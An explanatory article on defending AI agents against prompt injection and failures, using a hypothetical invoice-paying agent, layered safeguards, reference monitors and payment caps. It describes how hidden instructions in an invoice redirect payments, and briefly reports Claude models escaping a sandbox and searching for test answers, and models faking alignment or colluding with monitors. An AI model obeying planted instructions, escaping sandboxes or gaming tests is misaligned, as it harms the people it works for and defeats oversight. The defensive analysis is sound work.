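# Defence mechanisms for AI systems: hardening, layered safeguards and controls that limit damage

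## What is protected, from what, and by which kinds of measure

A deployed AI system consists of an AI model in use, the computers it runs on, the software around it and the accounts it can reach. Two kinds of measure protect the system and the people who depend on it. Prevention aims to stop unwanted actions before they happen, for example by training the model to refuse requests for malware. An impact limit caps the damage from an unwanted action, whatever caused it, as when the model is given a payment card with a $500 limit. Most systems need both, because training sometimes fails and a limit tight enough to keep any failure from hurting anyone would usually prevent the system from doing its job.

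Defence mechanisms matter more now that many AI systems are agents. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can act (run code, send mail, change records) as well as answer. *How we contain Claude across products*, by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that by 2026 they routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which they would have rejected a year earlier.

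### The parts of a system

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They can be stored on a disk, so a thief who copies them can run the model elsewhere without the owner's safeguards. The model itself is the weights in use, turning input into output. The environment is the computer, or the isolated part of one, where the agent works, including its files, passwords and network connections. Tools are the functions the surrounding software lets the model call, such as sending a message or querying a database. Outside content is the web pages, emails and documents that the agent reads but someone else wrote.

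In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe an agent as a loop. Software sends the model a prompt, reads the output, runs whatever function the output selects and puts the result into the next prompt. The weak point is that instructions from the user and data from outside, such as a sentence on a stranger's web page, both reach the model as text in its prompt. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, add that current models do not rigorously separate instructions from data, and that every turn of the loop is another chance for something to go wrong. If the agent keeps a memory between tasks, a planted instruction can persist there as a supposed fact and affect unrelated work later.

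A hypothetical office agent reads the mail sent to a company's accounts address, opens the invoices, checks them against the supplier records and pays them from the company's bank account. The AI company that sells access to the model holds the weights. The environment is a rented virtual machine, and the tools are the mailbox, the supplier records and the bank's payment interface. The outside content is the mail, which anyone can send.

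An invoice for $480 arrives. It looks ordinary on screen but contains hidden instructions for the agent to pay a different account and send back a copy of the supplier list. Nobody in the office has made a mistake, and the attacker has not logged in to anything. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides, opens with a similar case, in which a user only has to ask an agent for a summary of new mail.

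### Where harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers, and all three apply to the office agent. Misuse can be careless or malicious. A bookkeeper who finds the supplier check slow might tell the agent to skip it, and a dishonest one might have it pay a cousin. Model misbehaviour is harm that nobody asked for, such as a misread decimal point that turns $480 into $48,000. The invoice with the hidden text comes from an external attacker.

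Misbehaviour by the model remains a risk as models become more capable. Anthropic's engineers report that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. They have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish mistakes, where the system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Ordinary testing helps a lot against mistakes. They propose handling misalignment by treating the model as an untrusted insider, much as a bank treats an employee with access to the vault. They also identify structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people and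 systems with no single one at fault. Controls on one agent do little to address these risks.

Two attack terms recur in this field, and people often mix them up. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. Prompt injection means instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, which it then follows as if its user had given them. In a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker, whereas in the invoice case the user is the victim. (Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly. They call the invoice type "indirect" and keep "direct" for instructions that come from the user.)

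### Probability and damage

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework now under revision, treats risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

risk = probability of a failure × damage if it happens

Prevention lowers the probability that an attack succeeds, while impact limits reduce the damage if it does. Some made-up numbers for the office show how much their effects can differ. Suppose one hidden instruction in a thousand succeeds, and the agent can spend all $200,000 in the account. Each attempt then costs the company 0.001 × $200,000 = $200 on average. Training that halves the success rate reduces this to $100. If the success rate stays the same but the bank caps the agent's payments at $500 a day, and someone notices by evening, the average loss is at most 50 cents.

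The example makes the limit look better than it is, because it counts only money and leaves out the value of the supplier list. It also assumes that the office can operate on $500 a day, which a business with real suppliers probably cannot.

Engineers use "blast radius" to mean the worst damage a component could do with the access it has. Before the ceiling, the office agent's blast radius was the whole bank balance plus everything in the mailbox and the supplier records. Anthropic argues that training and safeguards have steadily made failure less likely, while the blast radius keeps growing as models gain ability and access. In April 2026 the company held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the blast radius too large. NIST warns against trying to remove risk entirely, since organisations cannot eliminate every failure and may waste scarce resources trying. It wants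 providers to document the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment.

Whether a measure is prevention or an impact limit depends on which event counts as the failure. A $500 payment ceiling prevents a $48,000 payment. But if the failure is the agent misreading an invoice or obeying a stranger, the same ceiling is an impact limit, because it doesn't make that failure less likely.

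Detection and recovery fall between the two. A monitor that spots a suspicious payment before the bank executes it lowers the probability of a loss, while one that raises the alarm an hour later can only keep the loss from growing. Díaz and colleagues want every agent to log its inputs, the tools it calls, the parameters it passes and the outputs it produces. But Anthropic's engineers point out that once planted text has steered an agent into sending data away, the log contains only a successful, authorised call.

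Recovery is not always possible. The office can restore damaged supplier records from a backup and may persuade the bank to recall a payment, but it cannot take back a leaked supplier list. The UT Austin slides make the same point: "disclosure has no undo". This is a good reason to spend more effort on blocking leaks than on blocking edits to files that have a backup.

### Fixed rules and probabilistic safeguards

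A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary software or hardware enforces in the same way whatever the model outputs. A probabilistic control, such as training or a classifier (a smaller model that labels inputs or outputs as suspicious), works most of the time but sometimes fails.

Díaz and colleagues describe a deterministic control that would suit the office well. A "policy engine" outside the model intercepts each action before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. In their example, it blocks any purchase above $500 and asks for confirmation between $100 and $500. It would therefore ask a person to confirm the $480 invoice, but that person would still have to notice that the account number was wrong. It would allow a $90 invoice without asking anyone.

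Fixed rules are predictable, and engineers can test and audit them, but they don't account for context. Sending an email after reading a document is sometimes what the user wanted and sometimes data theft, and Díaz and colleagues concede that a simple rule has difficulty distinguishing the two. A deterministic rule gives the same answer every time, but that answer may be wrong.

Probabilistic safeguards can take context into account and catch attacks that no rule-writer foresaw, but a persistent attacker is more likely to get past them. On one benchmark of prompt injection, Anthropic reports an attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result) of roughly 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the figure was 5–6%. A rate of 0.1% may be tolerable for an office that receives one hostile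 invoice a year, but the higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can send a hundred variants.

Several of the most useful deterministic controls are old ideas from computer security:

- Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task needs. NIST's *least privilege*, a glossary entry, applies the principle both to users and to processes that act for them. The office agent needs to read supplier records but has no reason to open the payroll. Díaz and colleagues would go further and have an agent's permissions change with the task in hand.
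- A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, processes and networks a program can reach. NIST's *Sandbox*, from the same glossary, has in mind software that may be malicious, and the idea carries over to a model that an attacker may have misled.
- Egress control is a rule, enforced outside the model, on what may leave an environment and where it may go. The office could let its virtual machine contact the bank and the mail server and nothing else.

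None of these measures requires anyone to work out why the agent misbehaved. Anthropic's engineers note that a password cannot leak from a sandbox it never enters, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a workaround the model devises. Google has promoted the same approach for an agent that handles refunds. The model does the reasoning while the infrastructure beneath it enforces strict limits, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*.

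Defence in depth combines such measures in several layers, so that harm occurs only if more than one layer fails. NIST's *defense-in-depth* stresses that the layers should include people and operations as well as technology. Oman's official definition, collected in Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, describes multiple layers that guard against the failure of a single component. Whether the layers fail separately matters more than how many there are. Vassilev and colleagues caution that detectors built on language models are themselves open to attack and may fail together with the models they monitor. The failure of several layers at once from a single weakness or event is called a common-cause failure.

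### The range of measures

The strongest protection comes from facilities designed to resist governments. There is no technical standard for AI called "military-grade", though the phrase might seem to fit these facilities. BGR's *Here's What 'Military-Grade' Encryption Really Means* explains that in consumer software the phrase is almost always a marketing term for AES-256, a strong and very common encryption algorithm, and doesn't imply testing or certification by the US military.

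U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires. The framework's strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, a category already defined in US law. The section leaves the specific controls to the department.

The nearest defined level for AI is Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out for the RAND Corporation in 2024. It is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what it would require. A facility at that level might keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights behind the office agent, but it would not protect against the invoice.

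| Measure | What it protects | Against whom | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-resistant facility (SL5) | Weights and research secrets | The most capable states, including their insiders | Measures specific to misaligned models; reliable detection of hostile content |
| Model training and classifiers | The model's behaviour | Misusers, outside attackers, the model's own errors | A miss rate, which grows with repeated attempts |
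| Sandbox with egress control | Files, passwords and networks outside the sandbox | Any source of harm that acts through the agent | Damage inside the sandbox; leaks through permitted channels |
| Least privilege for tools | Records and accounts the task does not need | The same | Abuse of access the task does need |
| Limit on a single action, such as a payment cap | Money or data at stake in that action | The same | Harm below the limit, and many small actions in a row |

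Measures lower in the table are cheaper and narrower, and they depend less on guessing who the adversary is. An office can set a payment cap in an afternoon, while SL5 needs buildings and hardware that take years to plan.

The evidence for these measures is very uneven. Theoretical results hold for every system that meets their assumptions, but it is hard to know whether a real system does. Engineering analyses work out what it would take to stop attackers who can't be recruited for a test, such as states. Controlled experiments provide miss rates under known conditions, but only for the attacks the experimenters thought to try. Data from products in use show how people treat a safeguard in everyday work, which may not be how its designers hoped. Incident investigations show how one particular set of defences failed, but it is rarely clear how widely the lessons apply. Security agencies and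 standards bodies use all of this evidence to make recommendations, sometimes before anyone has measured whether the recommended measures work.

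## Theory: why some failures get through, and when layers help

The invoice attack on the office agent is a type of failure that predates language models. Hardy described this type in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Each user could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, and let it overwrite the file.

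Every line of the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and could not specify which it was using for each file. Blocking particular file names would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there. Hardy's remedy is a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a token for that file.

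The office agent is the same kind of deputy, because it pays with the company's authority but takes the details of each payment from mail sent by strangers.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Hardy's compiler could be repaired. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies and that no comparable repair exists for them.

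The title draws a comparison with a well-understood attack on databases, which programs query in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a name field can make the database run it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a blank in it and the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the structure of the command without using the text, so whatever the visitor types can only be treated as a name, and nobody has to recognise hostile input.

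A language model has no counterpart to the blank. Instructions and outside text reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it predicts the next token. Developers can label outside text as data, train the model to give their instructions priority, or screen the text for attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't make internally. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a parser can separate code from data in SQL because SQL has a formal grammar, which natural language lacks. Training also teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

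David C therefore wants developers to assume that some risk of prompt injection will remain, limit what a misled model can do, and consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. The post recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The idea came out of an exchange between Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the office agent could not pay anybody after opening a stranger's invoice. That would be safe, but the office wants the agent to pay invoices.

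### What is proved and what is only likely

David C writes in the NCSC post that it is "very possible" developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. The argument concerns models as they work today, so it can't rule out a different design that avoids the problem. It also gives no error rate, and lacking a parser needn't mean frequent errors, since people have no parser for separating an order from a quotation of an order and still usually tell the two apart.

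Two groups of researchers have tried to turn the argument into a theorem. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, imagine an observer who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate any observer can achieve is

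error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.98, even the best observer is wrong 1% of the time. Some overlap is certain for single words, since "pay" enters the model as the same numbers whether the user or the invoice wrote it. Deeper in the model, where representations also reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume overlap without proving it. They add that training covers a finite number of examples, so it can't guarantee consistent behaviour across the unlimited ways of encoding the same content. They conclude that no mechanism working only inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

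An error above zero could still be as small as one in a billion. The property that Pant and colleagues study is also weaker than security. It requires the model's decisions about tools and refusals to depend on what outside text means and never on how it is encoded, so a model that obeyed every planted instruction in every encoding would satisfy it. The theorem also does not apply to systems that keep trusted and untrusted text apart by construction, or that let software outside the model, such as the policy engine that checks the office's payments, decide whether to permit each action.

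In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a narrower result about wrappers, meaning software that rewrites a prompt before the model sees it. No wrapper can do all three of these things: leave safe prompts alone, treat similar prompts similarly (mathematicians call this continuity), and make every output safe. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

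The proof assigns every prompt a danger score, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold. If the space of prompts is connected and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, some prompt exactly on the threshold has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave that threshold prompt unchanged, even though it isn't safe.

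A prompt that only just reaches the threshold may do little harm. To show that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises more steeply near that point than the wrapper can compensate for. They exempt training, output filters, human review and anything that blocks a prompt outright, such as a mail filter that deletes the suspicious invoice. Blocking is exempt because it is a sudden jump. Real prompts are made of separate symbols, and the version of the result for finite sets is milder. It shows that a complete defence must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one, which an office would accept if one of them was an attack.

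At most, these results show that a model which mixes trusted and untrusted text cannot guarantee its own safety. They do not prove Schneier's (2026) broader claim, in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case". The belief that attackers will keep finding usable gaps is based on experience. Before today's agents existed, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security observed in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that adaptive attackers might get around any single AI-specific defence published up to then.

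### The case that training will make the risk small enough

The large AI developers mostly accept that some risk will remain, and expect to make it small. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concedes that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". To find attacks before criminals do, the company trained a model to attack its browser agent in simulation. The attacking model tries an injection, receives a trace of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack. Engineers then train the agent against the attacks that worked. Outsiders can't see those reasoning traces, and OpenAI counts on that advantage to stay ahead of them.

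OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) is more optimistic about the long run. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist manipulation better than a human worker. Companies let customer service staff issue refunds even though some customers lie to them, so it would be odd to demand perfect resistance from an agent doing the same job. Anthropic says it aims for agents that can handle high-value tasks without *significant* injection risk. In a July 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Claude Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

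The comparison with human staff is fair for a single encounter but less convincing across many. A lie that works on one employee may fail on the next, but copies of a model have the same weaknesses. Anthropic warns that one text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. Besides resistance to manipulation, OpenAI wants fixed limits on the refunds an agent can give, and it accepts that the most resistant model may be too expensive for some uses.

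Much of the disagreement is therefore about quantities, above all how fast the risk grows with the number of attempts.

### Small miss rates and many attempts

If a safeguard misses an attack with probability p, it stops the attack with probability 1 − p. It stops n independent attacks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a miss rate of 1% and 100 attempts, this comes to 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

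| Miss rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Cutting the safeguard's miss rate to a tenth allows about ten times as many attempts at the same overall risk. An office would need a miss rate of about one in 2,000 to keep the overall risk below 5% over 100 attempts.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. Real attempts usually aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single try and 63% within 100 tries. The formula predicts 99% for 100 tries.

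One likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a miss rate of 2% and the other half can't be attacked. The average miss rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task, the attacker has succeeded only 43% of the time, because no number of attempts will work on half the tasks. An attacker who studies each failure, however, may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, in which case the formula gives too low a figure.

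The same arithmetic applies to a perfect test score. In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 5, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios with two extra safeguards switched on. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the true failure rate were 2.3% per scenario, 129 scenarios would still pass without a failure one time in twenty. The result is good evidence that the rate is low, but it doesn't show whether the rate is zero or 1%.

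Detection changes the sum by cutting the number of attempts. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt exposes the attacker, who is then shut out for good. An attacker with unlimited patience eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + d − pd)

For p = 1% and d = 10% this is about 9%, whereas without detection it would approach 100%. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the early versions leave traces. Detection helps less if the attacker can return with a new email address.

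### How layers combine

Adding layers can reduce the miss rate much faster than improving any one safeguard. Suppose the office has a filter on incoming mail, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, and a monitor that reviews payments. Each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now add a 2% chance of some event that defeats all three at once. The office is then exposed in that 2% of cases, and in 0.1% of the remaining 98%:

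0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%

The risk is 21 times higher than the independent calculation suggested, and almost all of it comes from the common cause. A fourth layer as good as the others would reduce the risk only to 2.01%, while halving the chance of the shared event would reduce it to about 1.1%. Once a common cause dominates, adding more layers of the same quality barely reduces the risk.

Layers' failures can also be correlated without any single event causing them. An invoice that gets past the mail filter is probably better made than the average attack, so it is also more likely to get past the model. If each layer would miss 10% of ordinary attacks, but the model and the monitor each miss half of what has already got past the layers before them, the joint failure rate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%.

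A layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to what it adds. In Anthropic's coding tests, a filter on incoming text eliminated about two-thirds of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only about a tenth of those on Claude Mythos 5, though the numbers of successes were small. Anthropic describes the two safeguards in its browser tests as failing independently, because one inspects incoming data and the other inspects outgoing actions. Working at different points makes them less likely to miss the same attacks, but it doesn't establish independence. Testing that would require comparing how often both miss the same attack with the product of their separate miss rates.

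The usual picture of layered protection is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. Each layer is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The model explains well why a serious accident rarely has only one cause. Critics in safety science object that it doesn't specify what the holes are or why they should line up, and that it depicts the slices as separate when real layers affect one another. Adding a mail filter, for example, may lead a bookkeeper to check account numbers less carefully.

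The Swiss cheese model also suits accidents better than attacks, because the holes line up by chance in an accident, while an attacker searches for a path through them and can often test each slice in turn.

### Whether AI safety techniques share weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to alignment techniques, which are methods used or proposed to give a model the right goals. They note that if ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures were perfectly correlated, the chance of all ten failing would be 10%, and nine of the techniques would add no protection.

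They then judge whether each of seven techniques would fail under each of seven general conditions. One condition is that a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour. Another is that models collude with the models assigned to check them. A third is that a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations.

The three cheapest techniques are also the most alike: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and "weak-to-strong" training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. By Dung and Mai's count, the last two have the same six weaknesses, and the first has five of them. All three add to the standard way of building language models, and all depend on judging an answer being easier than producing one. Because their weaknesses overlap so much, combining them adds much less protection than combining three independent layers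 would.

Some other pairs complement each other better. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty. Debate may expose a model that fakes good behaviour, which representation engineering could miss. Debate depends on the two models not colluding, and representation engineering doesn't have that weakness. Both are still vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, as is every technique on the list except Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future, so companies have a strong incentive not to use them.

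Their table records the reasoned judgement of two researchers, who call the analysis exploratory. It also doesn't measure how often two techniques that share a weakness would fail on the same occasion. But they are right to advise that a less reliable technique can be the better addition if it fails in different circumstances. Suppose the existing layer misses 10% of attacks. If a new layer misses only 5% of all attacks, but the old layer misses those too, 5% get through. If a less reliable layer misses 20%, independently of the old layer, 2% get through.

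### What makes layers fail together

For a deployed agent, the sources of common-cause failure are mostly things that several layers have in common:

- A shared base model. If the office's agent, mail filter and payment monitor are all versions of one model, wording that misleads one of them may well mislead the others.
- Shared training data. Berghoff and colleagues describe poisoning attacks, in which someone plants manipulated examples in a training set. The resulting model passes the usual tests and fails only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Safeguards trained on the same data can inherit the same gap, even if different companies built them. Berghoff and colleagues see similar risks in ready-made models and software frameworks that many developers reuse.
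- Shared credentials. If the login the agent uses for payments also opens the settings of the payment limit, anyone who controls the agent can raise the limit first and pay afterwards. Tymshare had this problem when one permission covered both the statistics and the bills.
- A shared service. If the filter, the approval queue and the log all run in one cloud account, a single outage can remove all of them. The damage then depends on whether the payment software refuses to act when the checks don't respond, or carries on without them.

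People can also be a common cause of failure. Dung and Mai point out that every safety technique depends on fallible humans who write its code. At a small company, one engineer may configure every layer and make the same mistaken assumption in each. A payment cap enforced by the bank avoids the first two problems because it involves no model. It avoids the problem of shared credentials only if the agent's login cannot change the cap.

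## Theory: how a limit bounds damage whatever the cause

A payment cap enforced by the bank holds even if every model in the office fails in the same way. The theory behind such limits comes from American military computing of the early 1970s, when it was applied to untrusted people and the programs they wrote.

The US Air Force wanted staff with different security clearances to share one computer, because separate machines and extra clearances were expensive. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported for a panel of experts that no commercial system could do this safely. Every team known to have tried to break into such systems had succeeded. Fixing the flaws a team found did not prove a system secure, since others might remain, and a failed break-in would not have proved it either.

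### A check outside the program

The panel wanted to control what a program could access, whatever its author intended. Anderson describes a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt to use a file, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. The list is in effect a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource, and each cell shows the permitted uses, such as "read" or "write".

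Anderson sets three requirements for the monitor. It must run on every access, since one unchecked route makes the other checks pointless. Programs must not be able to tamper with it. It must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the first two requirements.

A Honeywell operating system of the time failed on all three counts. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor was no better, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and testers had already broken into it.

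Whatever the program attempts, only actions that the monitor allows take effect, so the damage cannot exceed that of the worst sequence of allowed actions. Working out that worst case requires knowing what each allowed action can do, but nothing about the program. This matters because it follows from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever take a given action.

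*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, applies the idea to agents. It treats the model as an untrusted component and places checks wherever the agent can open files, run commands, use the network or save data. The aim is to block prohibited actions "regardless of their cause".

The guarantee is conditional. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a conceptual book by an IBM architect, assumes that every path to an action has a correct check, that the cryptographic keys are intact, and that the executed action is identical to the one checked. The last assumption fails if the office agent can still change the account number after the monitor approves a $90 payment, because the bank may then receive a payment the monitor never checked.

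Anderson also lists the assumptions behind the monitor, including reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communication lines and working hardware. If identification fails, even a perfect monitor in the office would not stop a thief who logs in as the owner.

### Rules for classified data, and general principles

A monitor enforces a policy that someone has to write. In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation began to publish a formal policy for classified data. Under its two main rules, a program running at the Secret level may read only documents marked Secret or lower, and may write only to documents marked Secret or higher.

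The second rule is meant to stop a dishonest program from copying Secret material into an unclassified file that anyone can read. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call this goal "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data without letting it release them. The rule seems backwards when applied to people, since those with a clearance write ordinary letters all the time.

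Bell and LaPadula's rules restrict leaks but not other kinds of harm. In their basic form, they let a program with a low clearance overwrite a document it is not allowed to read. Information can also escape through signals that nobody thought to classify, such as how busy the machine is. The rules are also strict. If the office treated its supplier list as Secret and outside mail as unclassified, an agent that had read the list could no longer write to any supplier. For related reasons, some recent agent designs track untrusted data through a program, and they have a similar drawback.

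Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper is best known for eight design principles. They drew these from experience because, according to a passage quoted in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, no complete method existed for keeping flaws out of large general-purpose systems. The slide set *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* gives most of the principles a line each. Two of the principles, "economy of mechanism" (keeping the design small) and "complete mediation" (checking every access), restate Anderson's requirements.

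"Fail-safe defaults" means refusing anything that isn't expressly allowed. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and staff may use only in an emergency. In the office, it means preferring a list of accounts the agent may pay to a list of known fraudsters. "Separation of privilege" requires two parties for a dangerous step, as when a large payment needs the bookkeeper's approval as well as the agent's. Saltzer and Schroeder's principles also include least privilege, and sharing as few subsystems as possible, which reduces common-cause failures.

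### Four kinds of limit

Limits on an agent can restrict what it reaches, how much it does, how long it can act and how permanent the effects are.

Permissions and sandboxes limit what an AI system can reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that a sandbox works only if it mediates every relevant effect. Shah and colleagues suggest disconnecting the model from networks and letting it communicate through one narrow interface. Engineers would then have much less code to trust, and might be able to prove that code correct.

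Choosing permissions is harder for an agent than for ordinary software. An Android app does a fixed job, so its developer can list in advance the permissions it needs, whereas an agent's job depends on what the user types next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating everyday requests into exact permissions as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, a monitor may correctly enforce a policy that grants the wrong permissions.

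Ceilings can limit how much an AI system spends, how many messages it sends or how much it deletes. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes an agent that approves invoices under a $50,000 ceiling, which ordinary code enforces. The code needs the amount in a separate field. If the agent sent a sentence instead, only another language model could interpret it, and an attacker could mislead that model too.

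The software that counts payments must run outside the agent and cover every route to the money. It must also handle payments that arrive at the same time. If it checks two of them before recording either, both may pass a limit that had room for only one.

Expiring credentials limit how long an agent has access. O'Reilly recommends issuing a dangerous credential for a single approved action and removing it afterwards. Expiry works only if the service checks it every time the credential is used and the agent cannot renew its own access. It also doesn't stop work already under way, such as a payment scheduled for next month.

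A stop switch ends access early, but somebody has to notice the problem and use it. The switch must be out of the agent's control and must stop every running copy of the agent and any jobs those copies have started elsewhere. Stopping can itself do harm if it interrupts the agent halfway through updating the records.

Staged changes, backups and undo functions limit permanence. The office could hold all payments until five o'clock so that the bookkeeper can cancel them, though the delay achieves nothing if nobody looks at the queue. For other changes, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out what exact restoration requires:

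- A full record of the earlier state must exist.
- Whoever makes the repair must already have the authority to write that state back.
- No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version.

A leaked supplier list fails the last requirement however many backups the office keeps.

In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a file from a backup made before the agent's edit also erased work that someone had added later. Merging the old version with the newer edits worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but the software set overlapping edits aside instead of resolving them.

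Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can call. They put 115 in the least reversible of five classes, which is more than half of the 203 tools that do anything beyond reading. These labels are rough, partly because AI helped draft them. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample, again with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched. In most of the mismatches, the review moved the tool to a less reversible class.

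*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that once an agent has taken a step without an exact undo, no improvement to the model can avoid the consequences. Only changes to the tools can reduce them, for example by adding a cancel function or moving irreversible steps to the end of the task. A better model might still make fewer wrong steps. If 90% of the steps in a task are harmless or exactly reversible, a 50-step task will contain about five that are neither. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes that an early irreversible action can narrow all the corrections available later.

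### What the invoice agent can lose

Suppose the bank refuses any payment from the agent above $200 and any payment after the tenth in an hour. Suppose also that someone always discovers a problem and stops the agent within three hours of the first bad payment. Then

maximum loss = $200 × 10 × 3 = $6,000

The maximum loss is the same whether the agent has misread a decimal point, followed malicious instructions in an invoice or started to steal, and it holds even if every payment in those three hours is fraudulent. Calculating it doesn't require an estimate of how likely any of these failures is. Without the limits, the agent could empty the $200,000 account.

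The maximum loss depends on how the bank counts payments. If it resets the count at the start of each clock hour, a three-hour period can overlap four clock hours, so the agent could make 40 payments worth $8,000. Counting the payments in the previous 60 minutes avoids this.

The bound also fails if the limits apply to each agent separately. Five agents with their own allowances could lose $30,000. If an agent can start helpers that each receive a fresh allowance, only the account balance limits the loss. The limits should therefore apply to the account as a whole. Splitting a payment helps an attacker less. The $480 invoice could become payments of $200, $200 and $80, which would all pass the $200 ceiling but use up three of the ten payments allowed that hour.

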